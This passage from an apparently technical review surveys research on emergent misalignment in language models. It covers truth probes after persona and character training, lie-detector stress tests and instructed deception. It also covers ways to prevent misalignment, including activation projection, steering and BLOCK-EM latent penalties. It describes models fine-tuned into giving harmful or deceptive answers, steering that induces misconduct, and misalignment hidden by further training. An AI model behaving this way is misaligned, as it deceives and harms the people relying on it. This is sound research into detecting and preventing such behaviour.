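Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the direction that separates true statements from false ones can change too. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the original truth direction and the truth direction in the misaligned model was 0.58. In two smaller Qwen models, it was 0.49 and 0.35.

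The researchers contrast this rotation with the truth direction's stability under persona fine-tuning, where the cosine was 0.97. But they measured that cosine at layer 30 and the one for emergent misalignment at layer 56. At layer 56, the average cosine was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. Character training therefore rotated the truth direction more than emergent misalignment did, so a large rotation is not specific to misaligned models.

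A cosine of 0.58 means that only about a third of the new direction's squared length lies along the old one. Whether this is still the same representation depends on the definition. If "the truth representation" means whatever currently separates true from false statements, the retrained probe still measures it. If it means one particular direction, the old and new probes measure partly different things, and a difference between their scores need not reflect a shift within a single representation. Ying and colleagues showed that probes with very different directions can rank statements almost identically, so the cosine alone cannot settle the question.

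A better test is to apply the original probe, rather than a retrained one, to the fine-tuned model. For emergent misalignment, this increased the lift from 0.29 to 0.48 for denials of atrocities and from 0.27 to 0.56 for praise of perpetrators. These claims therefore moved along the original truth direction, and retraining the probe did not create the result.

The size of the effect of character training is much less certain. At layer 56, the believed claims rose relative to the matched ones by the following amounts:

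| Scoring method | Relative rise |
|---|---|
| Retrained probe | 0.20 |
| Original probe and original scale | 0.04 |
| Original probe, rescaled to the trained model's true and false statements | 0.39 |

All three values are positive, but the largest is about ten times the smallest. One explanation is that character training brought true and false statements closer together along the original direction, so a small movement covers more of the remaining distance between them. When the researchers projected out a direction that separated believed claims from matched ones, 61 per cent of the effect remained, so the topics of the claims don't fully explain it.

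In Qwen 3 8B, the choice of probe changes which intervention appears to have the larger effect. The original probe gives a relative rise of 0.089 for persona fine-tuning and 0.050 for character training, while retrained probes give 0.047 and 0.089 respectively. The claim that character training goes deeper than persona fine-tuning therefore depends partly on behavioural evidence.

### Strong commitment with a small shift

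Character training made Llama defend the persona's false beliefs about as often as the misaligned model defended its own false claims, but it changed the truth reading less. The training may have taught Llama to stay in character under pressure without changing what it represents as true. Stubbornness alone can't explain the result, because Llama defended only 13.5 per cent of the matched false claims that the persona would have rejected, so it must have distinguished them from the persona's false beliefs.

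A model could use a separate representation of what the persona would endorse to decide which claims to defend, much as the arithmetic network chose between two answers, while still representing those claims as false. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe that separated believed claims from matched ones with 95 per cent accuracy. Its direction was almost orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The researchers did not steer along the probe's direction, so there is no evidence yet that the model uses it.

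Some results suggest that character training changes what the model represents as true. After this training, the model denied modern facts unknown to the persona 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Retrained probes also gave lower scores to truths that people of the persona's era would have rejected, although the original probe did not confirm this. Persona fine-tuning did not lower these scores on either kind of probe.

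The behavioural tests are also imperfect measures of belief. The misaligned models defended false claims in every category, including ordinary errors about geography, where the truth reading had hardly moved. Across the 13 categories, the rise in this reading did not reliably predict how often the model defended the claims and was unrelated to how often it reasoned from them. Emergent misalignment may therefore make a model generally less likely to back down, as well as changing how it represents some claims.

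For fine-tuned personas, the probes and the behaviour agreed better. Models defended about 7 per cent of claims whose truth score was one standard deviation below average and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so the probe captures at most part of what determines whether a model defends a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore use "belief" as shorthand for the combined results of the probes and the behavioural tests, and acknowledge that the probes might measure coherence or likelihood rather than truth.

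### When truth readings follow the role

Experiments with conversations seem to contradict the finding that role-play is shallow. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model a conversation in which an assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god, then asked yes-or-no questions. The direction scored answers to general science questions as usual. On questions about the conversation's subject, it reversed, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero.

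An earlier version of the direction reversed when the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, which suggested that the direction tracked the expected answer more than the facts. To prevent such reversals, the researchers included opposite-day examples when training the final version, but it still reversed in the longer conversations.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the reversals reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change of belief. When the model read an argument between two AI characters about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A request to review the chakras conversation, followed by a self-critical reply, moved the readings partway back. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the assistant itself made the claims.

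Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies read the model's activations at different points. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a user's statement. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the word "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply, where the activation could also reflect whether the answer suits the role. This may not be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they put the statements in the assistant's turn.

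In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined what lie-detection probes pick up. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded either as the default assistant or as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They placed the true and false answers to each question under the same character's system prompt, so that probes could not use the prompt to tell them apart. Many of the eight existing probes failed this test.

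To find out why, they built three tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it:

| What conflicts with truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples reward wrong answers, making another wrong answer more likely |
| The persona's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
| Following instructions | The wrong answer uses the requested square brackets and the right one does not |

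Every existing probe failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, with examples of both correct and incorrect answers that broke an instruction. It passed all three tests and was the best at separating true from false answers when the model was in character.

This is good evidence that models still represent basic facts as the default assistant does while playing someone who denies them. If a probe's output changes with the persona, the probe may be measuring truth poorly, even if the model still represents the same facts as true. But the models may not use these representations when they answer in character. The researchers also kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly and consistently, so the result may not extend to facts about which a model answers less reliably.

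Personas may have a different effect on how models represent contested claims. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told models to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial Wikipedia statements, with no persona, then applied them to 360 statements on subjects such as election integrity and climate change. The probes' ratings leaned towards the persona's politics. They applied the probes just before the model replied, so the probes may partly have detected the answer it was about to give.

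However, the political personas also changed how concepts relate to each other. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words along a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. Without a system prompt, positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). So a persona can reorganise a model's evaluative concepts even if its representations of basic facts don't change, and judgements about contested claims may depend on both.

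Directly instructing a model to lie separates deception from role-play, but it raises the same problem of interpretation. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to judge statements incorrectly, and its accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97 to 10 per cent. Probes could still predict its answer from the middle layers. They suggest that the model still represents the facts and that later layers switch the answer. But when a model reverses nearly every answer, a probe that predicts the answer also predicts the truth with the labels swapped, so this result cannot show whether the middle layers represent the truth or the answer the model will give. The largest changes in SAE latents came at around layers 10 to 15 of 32, which does not fit a purely late switch very well.

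### How persona steering changes accuracy

A persona can also make a model less accurate without changing what it represents as true, for example by disrupting its reasoning. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on six benchmarks. For each Big Five trait, they identified one set of feed-forward neurons that was more active in text expressing a high level of the trait and another that was more active in text expressing a low level, then strengthened one set and suppressed the other. This gave ten personas, which they tested in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families and in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes.

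The effects depended strongly on the task. Averaged across the four families, every persona improved instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points. Every persona also reduced accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion reduced it most, by 39.5 points, from an average of about 62 per cent without steering to roughly 22 per cent. The direction of the effect varied more between models on GPQA, which tests expert scientific knowledge, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories.

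Some of these changes in performance probably have little to do with personality. High and low levels of the same trait both improved instruction-following and harmed reasoning, which suggests a general effect of altering these neurons. Chen and colleagues did not alter random neurons for comparison. Comparing the two levels of a trait cancels that shared effect. Across models and tasks, high openness scored 11.2 points above low openness and high extraversion 10.4 points above low extraversion, while high neuroticism scored 1.9 points below low neuroticism.

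Model size also mattered in the Qwen family. The effects of steering on BBH and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on instruction-following stayed large at every size. The smallest model scored only 12 per cent on BBH and 14 per cent on GSM8K without steering, so it had little accuracy to lose, which may explain why the effects were smaller there. But the 14-billion-parameter model scored 78 and 90 per cent without steering, so this does not explain its weak effects. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning becomes more robust in larger models. The steering may also have expressed the traits less strongly in the largest model, although it still had a large effect on instruction-following.

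The steering method may matter as much as the persona. The persona vectors that Izawa and colleagues used left general knowledge mostly intact, which suggests that changing the persona need not disturb it. Chen and colleagues did not apply truth probes to their steered models, so the losses they found could come from broken reasoning, lost recall or badly formatted answers rather than from a change in what the models represented as true.

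## Removing a concept from activations during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data rarely determine how a model will behave on other inputs. A model trained to give risky financial advice can fit its data by learning something specific to finance, or by learning to imitate a reckless character who gives bad advice about everything. Both solutions fit the training examples, but only the second leads to emergent misalignment. If an experimenter removes the representation of the reckless character from the model's activations during training, the model has to fit the data some other way.

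*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises earlier work arguing that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one, which would explain why training reaches it. The rate of misalignment also depends on the training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they updated every weight. Raising the rank of the LoRA correction from 1 to 64, which allows a wider range of weight changes, lowered the rate from 10.4 to 1.3 per cent.

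They suggest that a tightly constrained update relies on a bad character the model already represents, while a freer update can build something specific to code. In support, they found that moving the original model's activations towards that character reduced the loss on insecure code. But the reduction on secure code was about 70 per cent as large, so most of the benefit was not specific to bad behaviour.

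### How projection changes training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced the removal method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. Throughout training, it replaces the activation h at chosen layers with

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h,

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted concept.

Applied during training, projection also limits what the earlier layers can learn. Training adjusts their weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to h. If g′ is the gradient with respect to h′, the chain rule gives

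g = (I − VVᵀ)ᵀg′ = (I − VVᵀ)g′.

Since VᵀV = I, the component of g along V is

Vᵀg = Vᵀg′ − VᵀVVᵀg′ = 0.

Earlier layers therefore get no gradient through this point that would train them to write more or less of the concept. Later layers can still learn to write it unless the experimenter applies the projection there too.

Suppose fine-tuning can add a shift b = (b₁, b₂) to an activation that starts at (0, 0). The first coordinate represents a reckless speaker and affects answers on every subject, while the second changes only for questions about finance. Later layers compute a score for risky financial advice, 2h₁ + h₂, and the training data require a score of 5. The shifts (2.5, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 5) all produce this score. Gradient descent from zero follows the score's gradient, (2, 1), and stops at b = (2, 1). On unrelated questions only the first coordinate shifts, which gives a recklessness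 score of 2 × 2 = 4.

If the experimenter projects out the first coordinate, the score becomes h₂ and its gradient becomes (0, 1). Training now stops at (0, 5), which fits the data equally well but doesn't change unrelated answers. Both remain true when the projection is turned off, because the model never learned a shift along the first coordinate. But if the score had depended only on the first coordinate, the gradient would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

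According to Drake and Eberstadt, the original method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Casademunt and colleagues compared the original model with one that was already misaligned, using principal component analysis or an SAE to find candidate directions. People then chose which directions to remove. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports in its review that this human selection was necessary, because removing the leading principal components without it eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task. The review also notes that adding 100 benign examples to the training data worked as well, so the method is mainly useful when a developer cannot change the data.

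### A persona subspace in the original model

In that paper, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf looked for the unwanted concept in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model generated a response under a neutral system prompt, then processed that response twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer.

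Nadaf repeated this for 12 prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. In each domain, the differences across 24 middle layers yielded a four-dimensional subspace. For two subspaces with bases A and B, the overlap was

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / 4,

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average between domains was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. The lowest value for any pair was 0.479, between medicine and code.

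Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more between domains, at 0.801, probably because formal prose looks much the same in medicine as in code. Nadaf tested whether the persona was just a style by comparing the subspace shared by the four persona contrasts with the one shared by the style contrasts. Their overlap was 0.182, so the two are mostly distinct but not independent.

It is less certain that different kinds of harmful training all use one persona. Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction for each of four training datasets (insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice). When they adjusted for the covariance of the activations, the cosine between the finance and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest adjusted cosine was 0.27, between code and medicine. Nadaf's overlap measure lacks this adjustment, and the persona prompts shared a sentence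 template, so the measure may overstate how much the domains have in common.

"Pre-existing" here means only that the subspace was present before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf extracted it from a chat model, so either pretraining or chat training could have created it. Drake and Eberstadt detected their persona direction in a pretrained model with an AUROC of about 0.89, but steering the model along that direction mainly made its text incoherent.

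### Projecting out the persona subspace

Nadaf fine-tuned the chat model on risky financial advice with LoRA, while projecting a persona subspace of up to four dimensions out of the activations at layers 18, 24 and 30 of 48. The projection was applied at every token during training and switched off before testing. The test therefore measured what the weights had learned without the subspace, not the immediate effect of removing it. Switching off the projection also restored the activations' usual component in the subspace, which had been absent throughout fine-tuning.

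A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer to an unrelated question counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The second measure below is the share of answers about finance that were reckless, as the training data taught:

| Training | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.902 |
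| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace projected out | 27.5% | 0.894 |

The first column combines three training runs and 2,100 answers for each condition. Misalignment was absent at every checkpoint and rose to only 0.02 per cent when Nadaf trained the model for a second pass. Projection also reduced misalignment from 25.9 per cent to zero when the training data contained bad advice about extreme sports.

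The persona subspace partly overlaps with the direction for the default assistant, with an average cosine of 0.565. Projection might therefore have worked by changing the assistant in general. When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, misalignment was still zero.

Like other random projections, this control is lenient. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer control would remove as much of the activations as projecting out the persona subspace does. Without that control, it remains possible that projecting out any heavily used subspace would have interfered with the training.

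### Did the model learn anything from the data?

The most serious problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that the projected model stopped giving reckless financial advice altogether. Nadaf had aimed to keep this score within 0.05 of the original. The experiment was supposed to prevent the broad behaviour while preserving the narrow one, but it removed both. Projection may have stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the first place, leaving it nothing to generalise.

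The alignment scores are consistent with this explanation, because the projected model scored almost as well as a model that was never trained on the harmful data. It averaged about 93 out of 100 on unrelated questions, while the original chat model scored about 95 when Nadaf steered it slightly in a random direction, which should barely affect it.

The choice of measure also made partial success hard to detect. The judge scored both behaviours on the same alignment scale, with a threshold of 50 for financial advice and 30 for other answers, so any intervention that raises alignment on every subject will reduce both rates. A model trained on benign data kept its narrow behaviour perfectly under projection, but this is weak evidence that the method preserves learning, because the model's score rose with alignment.

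Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice expresses the same character that the projection removes. This is plausible, and corresponds to the case in the two-number example where only the first coordinate affects the score. But if so, we cannot tell from these data whether projection steers training towards a narrow solution. A better test would use data that teach both a useful skill and an unwanted trait, and measure the two separately.

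Nadaf did not test whether the projected model could still write in the voice of a bad character. If it could not, the projection may have removed a general ability to represent characters, not just a tendency to become a harmful one.

### Adding the subspace to the original model

Steering the original model avoids this problem, because it involves no training. Nadaf added the leading direction of the persona subspace at the same three layers, in proportion to the typical length of the activations there:

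| Steering strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |

Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these strengths. The highest rate exceeds the 27.7 per cent from harmful fine-tuning, but it depends on how Nadaf counted. Averaging over individual answers rather than over groups of questions, and including answers close to the subject of the training data, gives 58.3 per cent for the same text. Fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were coherent at a strength of 0.5.

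This is good evidence that the direction can produce broad misconduct, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through it. The contrasting prompts described the writer as harmful or helpful, so adding the difference between their activations may just be another way of asking for harmful text.

Other experiments have found effects of very different sizes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracted vectors from models that had undergone narrow harmful fine-tuning. Adding these vectors to the original models caused more misalignment than the fine-tuning had. When Drake and Eberstadt transferred a persona direction between two models that shared only their pretraining, 2.8 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions.

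*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how often models wrote code in response to questions unrelated to code. Subtracting a direction from fine-tuned models strongly suppressed this behaviour, but adding it to models that had not been fine-tuned had little effect. The result may reflect a coding habit more than a harmful character.

### Projecting weight updates instead of activations

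Nadaf also tried to keep the fine-tuned weights from writing along the persona subspace. This experiment trained only the matrices that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks to the residual stream. At each step, Nadaf removed part of the gradient for B, the LoRA matrix that determines which directions the update can write to:

∇B ← (I − UUᵀ)∇B.

The columns of U combine the persona subspaces from the three layers. The results were:

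| Weight update | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 26.7% | 0.801 |
| Persona component removed | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Only persona component kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Removing the persona component from the updates had almost no effect, even though projecting the same subspace out of the activations eliminated misalignment. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so each can be compared only with its own control.

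The two methods can differ because a layer can change the persona without writing along the persona direction. Suppose the first of two coordinates represents the persona, and a later layer already copies the second coordinate into the first. If an early layer learns to write along the second coordinate, the persona will change even though the early layer never writes to the first. Filtering the early layer's updates doesn't prevent this, but a projection after the later layer removes the change from the first coordinate.

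Mahmoud and colleagues did preserve refusals during fine-tuning by filtering gradients in a similar way. Nadaf built a different subspace from the weight changes in three misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tune from writing to it. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, measured in log-probability, by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, and the model became much worse at depicting a bad character on request.

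### Edits after training

Removing the persona subspace seems to work better during training than afterwards. When applied during training, it eliminated misalignment. When Nadaf instead projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model as it generated answers, the misalignment rate fell only from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent. Removing a random subspace left the rate at 28.2 per cent.

This may be because a trained model can produce the misconduct in other ways, or because projection at three layers is too weak. Nadaf describes an experiment by Soligo and colleagues that supports the second explanation. Removing one direction from a misaligned model at a single layer reduced the rate of misalignment from 17 to 4 per cent, and removing it at every layer reduced the rate to 0.25 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt likewise reduced misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice from 21.4 to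 9.8 per cent by projecting at a group of layers. Projecting at all layers reduced it to 3.1 per cent but made the answers less coherent.

Steering can also leave a model partly misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice made 40.7 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's answers misaligned. Steering the model towards honesty reduced this to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method. The steered model scored higher than the original model on an honesty test, so the remaining misalignment was not simply dishonesty.

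Nadaf also tried three edits to model weights:

| What the edit removed | Model edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned disposition, apart from the ability to depict bad characters | Original | It harmed depiction at least as much as it reduced misalignment |
| The persona component of the fine-tuning update | Misaligned | It did not reduce misalignment more than the narrow behaviour |
| The persona subspace in six weight matrices | Original | Steering could still induce misalignment at the same strength |

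In the second edit, the persona component made up only about 0.3 per cent of the update, so deleting it unsurprisingly did little. After the third edit, Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again and found about 97 per cent of it within the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear, which other layers could still write to.

These results are weaker evidence against repairing a misaligned model than they appear, because two of the three edits were made to the original model. The third edit was also unlikely to pass the steering test, because steering added the persona direction directly to the activations and the edit had not changed how later layers respond to it. Nadaf notes that the tests measured the probabilities of fixed answers without generating new ones, and that all three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight changes. Another way of choosing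 the weight directions might work better.

More training can also hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions. So a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions is not enough to show that any of these repairs has worked.

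### Projection with insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt also tested projection during training, with different data and a larger model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA while projecting a single persona direction out of its late layers, then removed the projection before testing. Unlike Nadaf, they needed a misaligned model first, because they computed the direction from misaligned and aligned answers.

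Misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, while projecting out a random direction lowered it only to 4.4 per cent. Each figure comes from one training run and 800 answers, or roughly 38, 13 and 35 misaligned answers respectively. The agreement with Nadaf is encouraging, but projection did not eliminate the behaviour here.

Drake and Eberstadt also report that the model kept the narrow coding skill. It wrote insecure code 8.0 per cent of the time, close to the 10.4 per cent under the random projection. This would answer the main objection to Nadaf's experiment, but two other figures weaken the evidence. Under ordinary LoRA training the rate was 27.8 per cent, so both projections may have suppressed most of the narrow behaviour. A model they trained on secure code by updating all its weights still wrote insecure code 9.7 per cent of the time. If these measurements are comparable, a rate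 of 8.0 per cent does not show that the projected model learned anything from the insecure examples.

Changing the training prompts, which required no access to the activations, worked better in the same model. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, misalignment fell from 4.75 per cent to zero, and the share of coherent code rose from 65 to 87 per cent. The rate of insecure code fell to 9.7 per cent, so this method also reduced the narrow behaviour.

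### Why steering away can increase misalignment

In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona throughout training instead of projecting the persona out. They trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Once they removed the steering for testing, misalignment rose from 24.0 to 51.2 per cent in one run, and from an average of 24.2 to 49.7 per cent across three runs. Steering in random directions left misalignment between 15.5 and 19.4 per cent, so the increase was specific to the persona.

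The two-number example shows how this can happen. Steering away by 2 changes the activation during training to (b₁ − 2, b₂), so the score is 2b₁ + b₂ − 4. To reach 5, training has to make up for the missing 4 as well. The gradient is still (2, 1), because subtracting a constant does not change it, and training stops at (3.6, 1.8). Once the steering ends, the model has a larger persona component than it would have learned without any intervention:

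| Intervention during training | Shift the model learns | Persona component afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Projection | (0, 5) | 0 |
| Steering away by 2 | (3.6, 1.8) | 3.6 |
| Steering towards by 2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 |

Projection removes anything the model adds along the persona direction, so adding more cannot reduce the loss. Steering away from the persona leaves the gradient intact and creates a shortfall that the model can reduce by learning more of the persona. The last row corresponds to the preventative steering that Tang and colleagues used.

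The example may also explain a result from Drake and Eberstadt, who steered the 7-billion-parameter model towards the persona while training it on insecure code. This caused no more misalignment than steering in a random direction, and they conclude that moving along a direction is not enough to install the persona in the weights. But if the steering already supplies the persona during training, there is little reason to expect the weights to learn it. The test was also not very sensitive, because insecure code had little effect on models of this size without steering.

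Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast between the two operations to the training data. In their account, removing the persona works when it is a shortcut for learning a task with no stated harmful purpose, such as writing insecure code. It can backfire with openly harmful advice, where the persona is part of a more distributed solution. Nadaf attributes the contrast to the operation itself, since projection sets the persona component to zero while steering away can make it strongly negative.

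Nadaf's own results favour the second explanation, because projection worked on openly harmful advice about finance and sports. Nadaf also cites the reduction from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent as evidence that projection works with bad medical advice when training updates all the weights. However, Drake and Eberstadt describe that projection as applied to the finished model, so the reduction does not show what projection would do during training.

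The two training experiments by Drake and Eberstadt also differed in model size, data and fine-tuning method, any of which could have contributed to the opposite results. Neither paper compares projection with steering away while holding all of these fixed. Running both operations on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same medical data would show whether the choice of operation alone produced the opposite results.

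## Penalising selected features during fine-tuning

Projection removes a concept from the activations throughout training, including the part the model ordinarily uses. A milder method leaves the concept in place and penalises the model only when training strengthens that concept. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) applied such a penalty to 20 SAE latents. Unlike Nadaf's projected model, the penalised models still learned to give the bad advice in the training data, but they misbehaved much less on other subjects. The misalignment returned with longer training.

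### Selecting latents by their effects

The method starts with the original chat model and a copy that ordinary fine-tuning has already made misaligned. In the main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu made the copy by using LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect financial advice. They then searched the roughly 131,000 latents of an SAE at layer 20 of 32, using a procedure similar to the one used to find the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

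They first ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misconduct and compared each latent's average activation. As candidates, they chose the 250 latents whose activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most. A change in activation does not show that a latent causes misalignment, so they tested every candidate by steering both models. If a latent does contribute to misalignment, steering the original model in the direction that fine-tuning moved the latent should induce misalignment, and steering the misaligned model the opposite way should reduce it. Each latent's score is the sum of these two effects. For example, a latent would score 25 points if steering raised misalignment from 0 to 15 per cent in the original model and lowered it from 40 to 30 per cent in the misaligned one.

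This test used fixed steering strengths for all latents, although some latents make the text incoherent at strengths where others do not. For each of the best 80 or so, the researchers tried a range of strengths and found the largest that left at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They compared the latents at those strengths and kept 20. For the set used in the main results, they required every latent to have some effect in both tests, then ranked the latents by the size of the repair.

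### The penalty

During the new fine-tuning run, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text as the model in training. Let z be a latent's activation in the model in training and z₀ its activation in the frozen copy. K⁺ is the set of selected latents that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ is the set of those that fell. The loss is

L = L_SFT + λ · L_block

L_block = mean over tokens of [ Σ_K⁺ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ_K⁻ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

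Here L_SFT is the ordinary training loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. The mean covers only the responses the model is learning to give, not the user's questions.

Suppose a latent in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the original model. If training raises it to 2.1, L_block is 0.1² = 0.01, which adds 10 to the loss when λ is 1,000. A rise to 2.01 adds only 0.1, because the penalty grows with the square of the change. A fall to 1.9 adds nothing. For a latent in K⁻, only decreases are penalised, so a fall to 1.9 adds 10.

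The fine-tuned model can therefore still use a latent as much as the original model did. The penalty also allows any weight change that doesn't affect the selected latents, unlike the gradient filtering that Mahmoud and colleagues used to protect refusals.

### Results in Llama-3.1-8B

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to select latents. Two judge models rated the severity of each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice raised misalignment from zero to 40 per cent. Penalising the selected latents at a strength of 1,000 lowered it to 21 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. At a strength of 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. Each prompt accounts for about 3.4 percentage points, so small differences between these rates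 mean little.

Freezing the later layers improved the trade-off between misalignment and incoherence. The penalty acts at layer 20, so its gradient reaches only the layers up to that point, and layers 21 to 32 learn from the training data alone. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty. Much of the earlier incoherence may have come from these layers adapting to activations that the penalty had constrained.

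The latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the 20 latents they had found on financial advice while training on six other datasets: wrong advice about health, law, careers, education and cars, and code with vulnerabilities. At a penalty strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the rate of the narrow behaviour taught by the data fell by a relative 4.1 per cent. Latents found on health advice likewise reduced misalignment from financial advice. When they repeated the whole procedure on a smaller Llama model and on Qwen2.5-7B, misalignment also fell substantially.

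A larger set of 42 latents seems to have worked even better, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The reported reduction in misalignment ranges from 95 to 98 per cent, and the reported gain in the narrow behaviour is 40 per cent in the text but 25 per cent in a caption.

The result for the narrow behaviour is the most informative. Nadaf's experiment left open whether the narrow and broad misbehaviour could be separated. Here the model learned to give bad financial advice, and the selected latents were no stronger than usual when it did so. The narrow behaviour evidently does not require them to rise above their ordinary level.

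### Does it matter which latents?

Penalising 20 randomly chosen latents did not reduce misalignment. Like projecting out a random direction, this is a weak control, because most SAE latents are inactive on any given text and penalising an inactive latent has no effect. In a stricter comparison, penalising the 20 latents whose activations had changed most reduced misalignment only partly, and much less than penalising the latents that had passed the steering tests. Selecting latents by their steering effects therefore improves on selecting them only by how much their activations change.

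The direction of the penalty matters too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method became much weaker when they randomly swapped latents between the rising and falling groups, and it also became weaker when they penalised only one group. Misalignment thus seems to involve losing some features as well as gaining others, which fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that harmful training weakens latents for refusal and the assistant's identity. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise examines the 1,000 latents in GPT-4o whose activation fell most after training on bad advice.

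### Four other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with four others, which differ in what they change and in what a developer has to know before training:

| Method | What it changes | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK-EM | Adds a penalty on selected latents | An SAE, a misaligned copy of the model and the steering tests |
| Preventative steering | Adds a vector for the unwanted trait to the activations during training | A name for the trait and prompts that induce it |
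| Inoculation prompting | Adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts | A prompt that induces the trait |
| KL regularisation | Penalises predictions that differ from the original model's | A trusted original model |
| Test-time steering | Alters activations after training, whenever the model runs | A direction for the trait and control of the deployed model |

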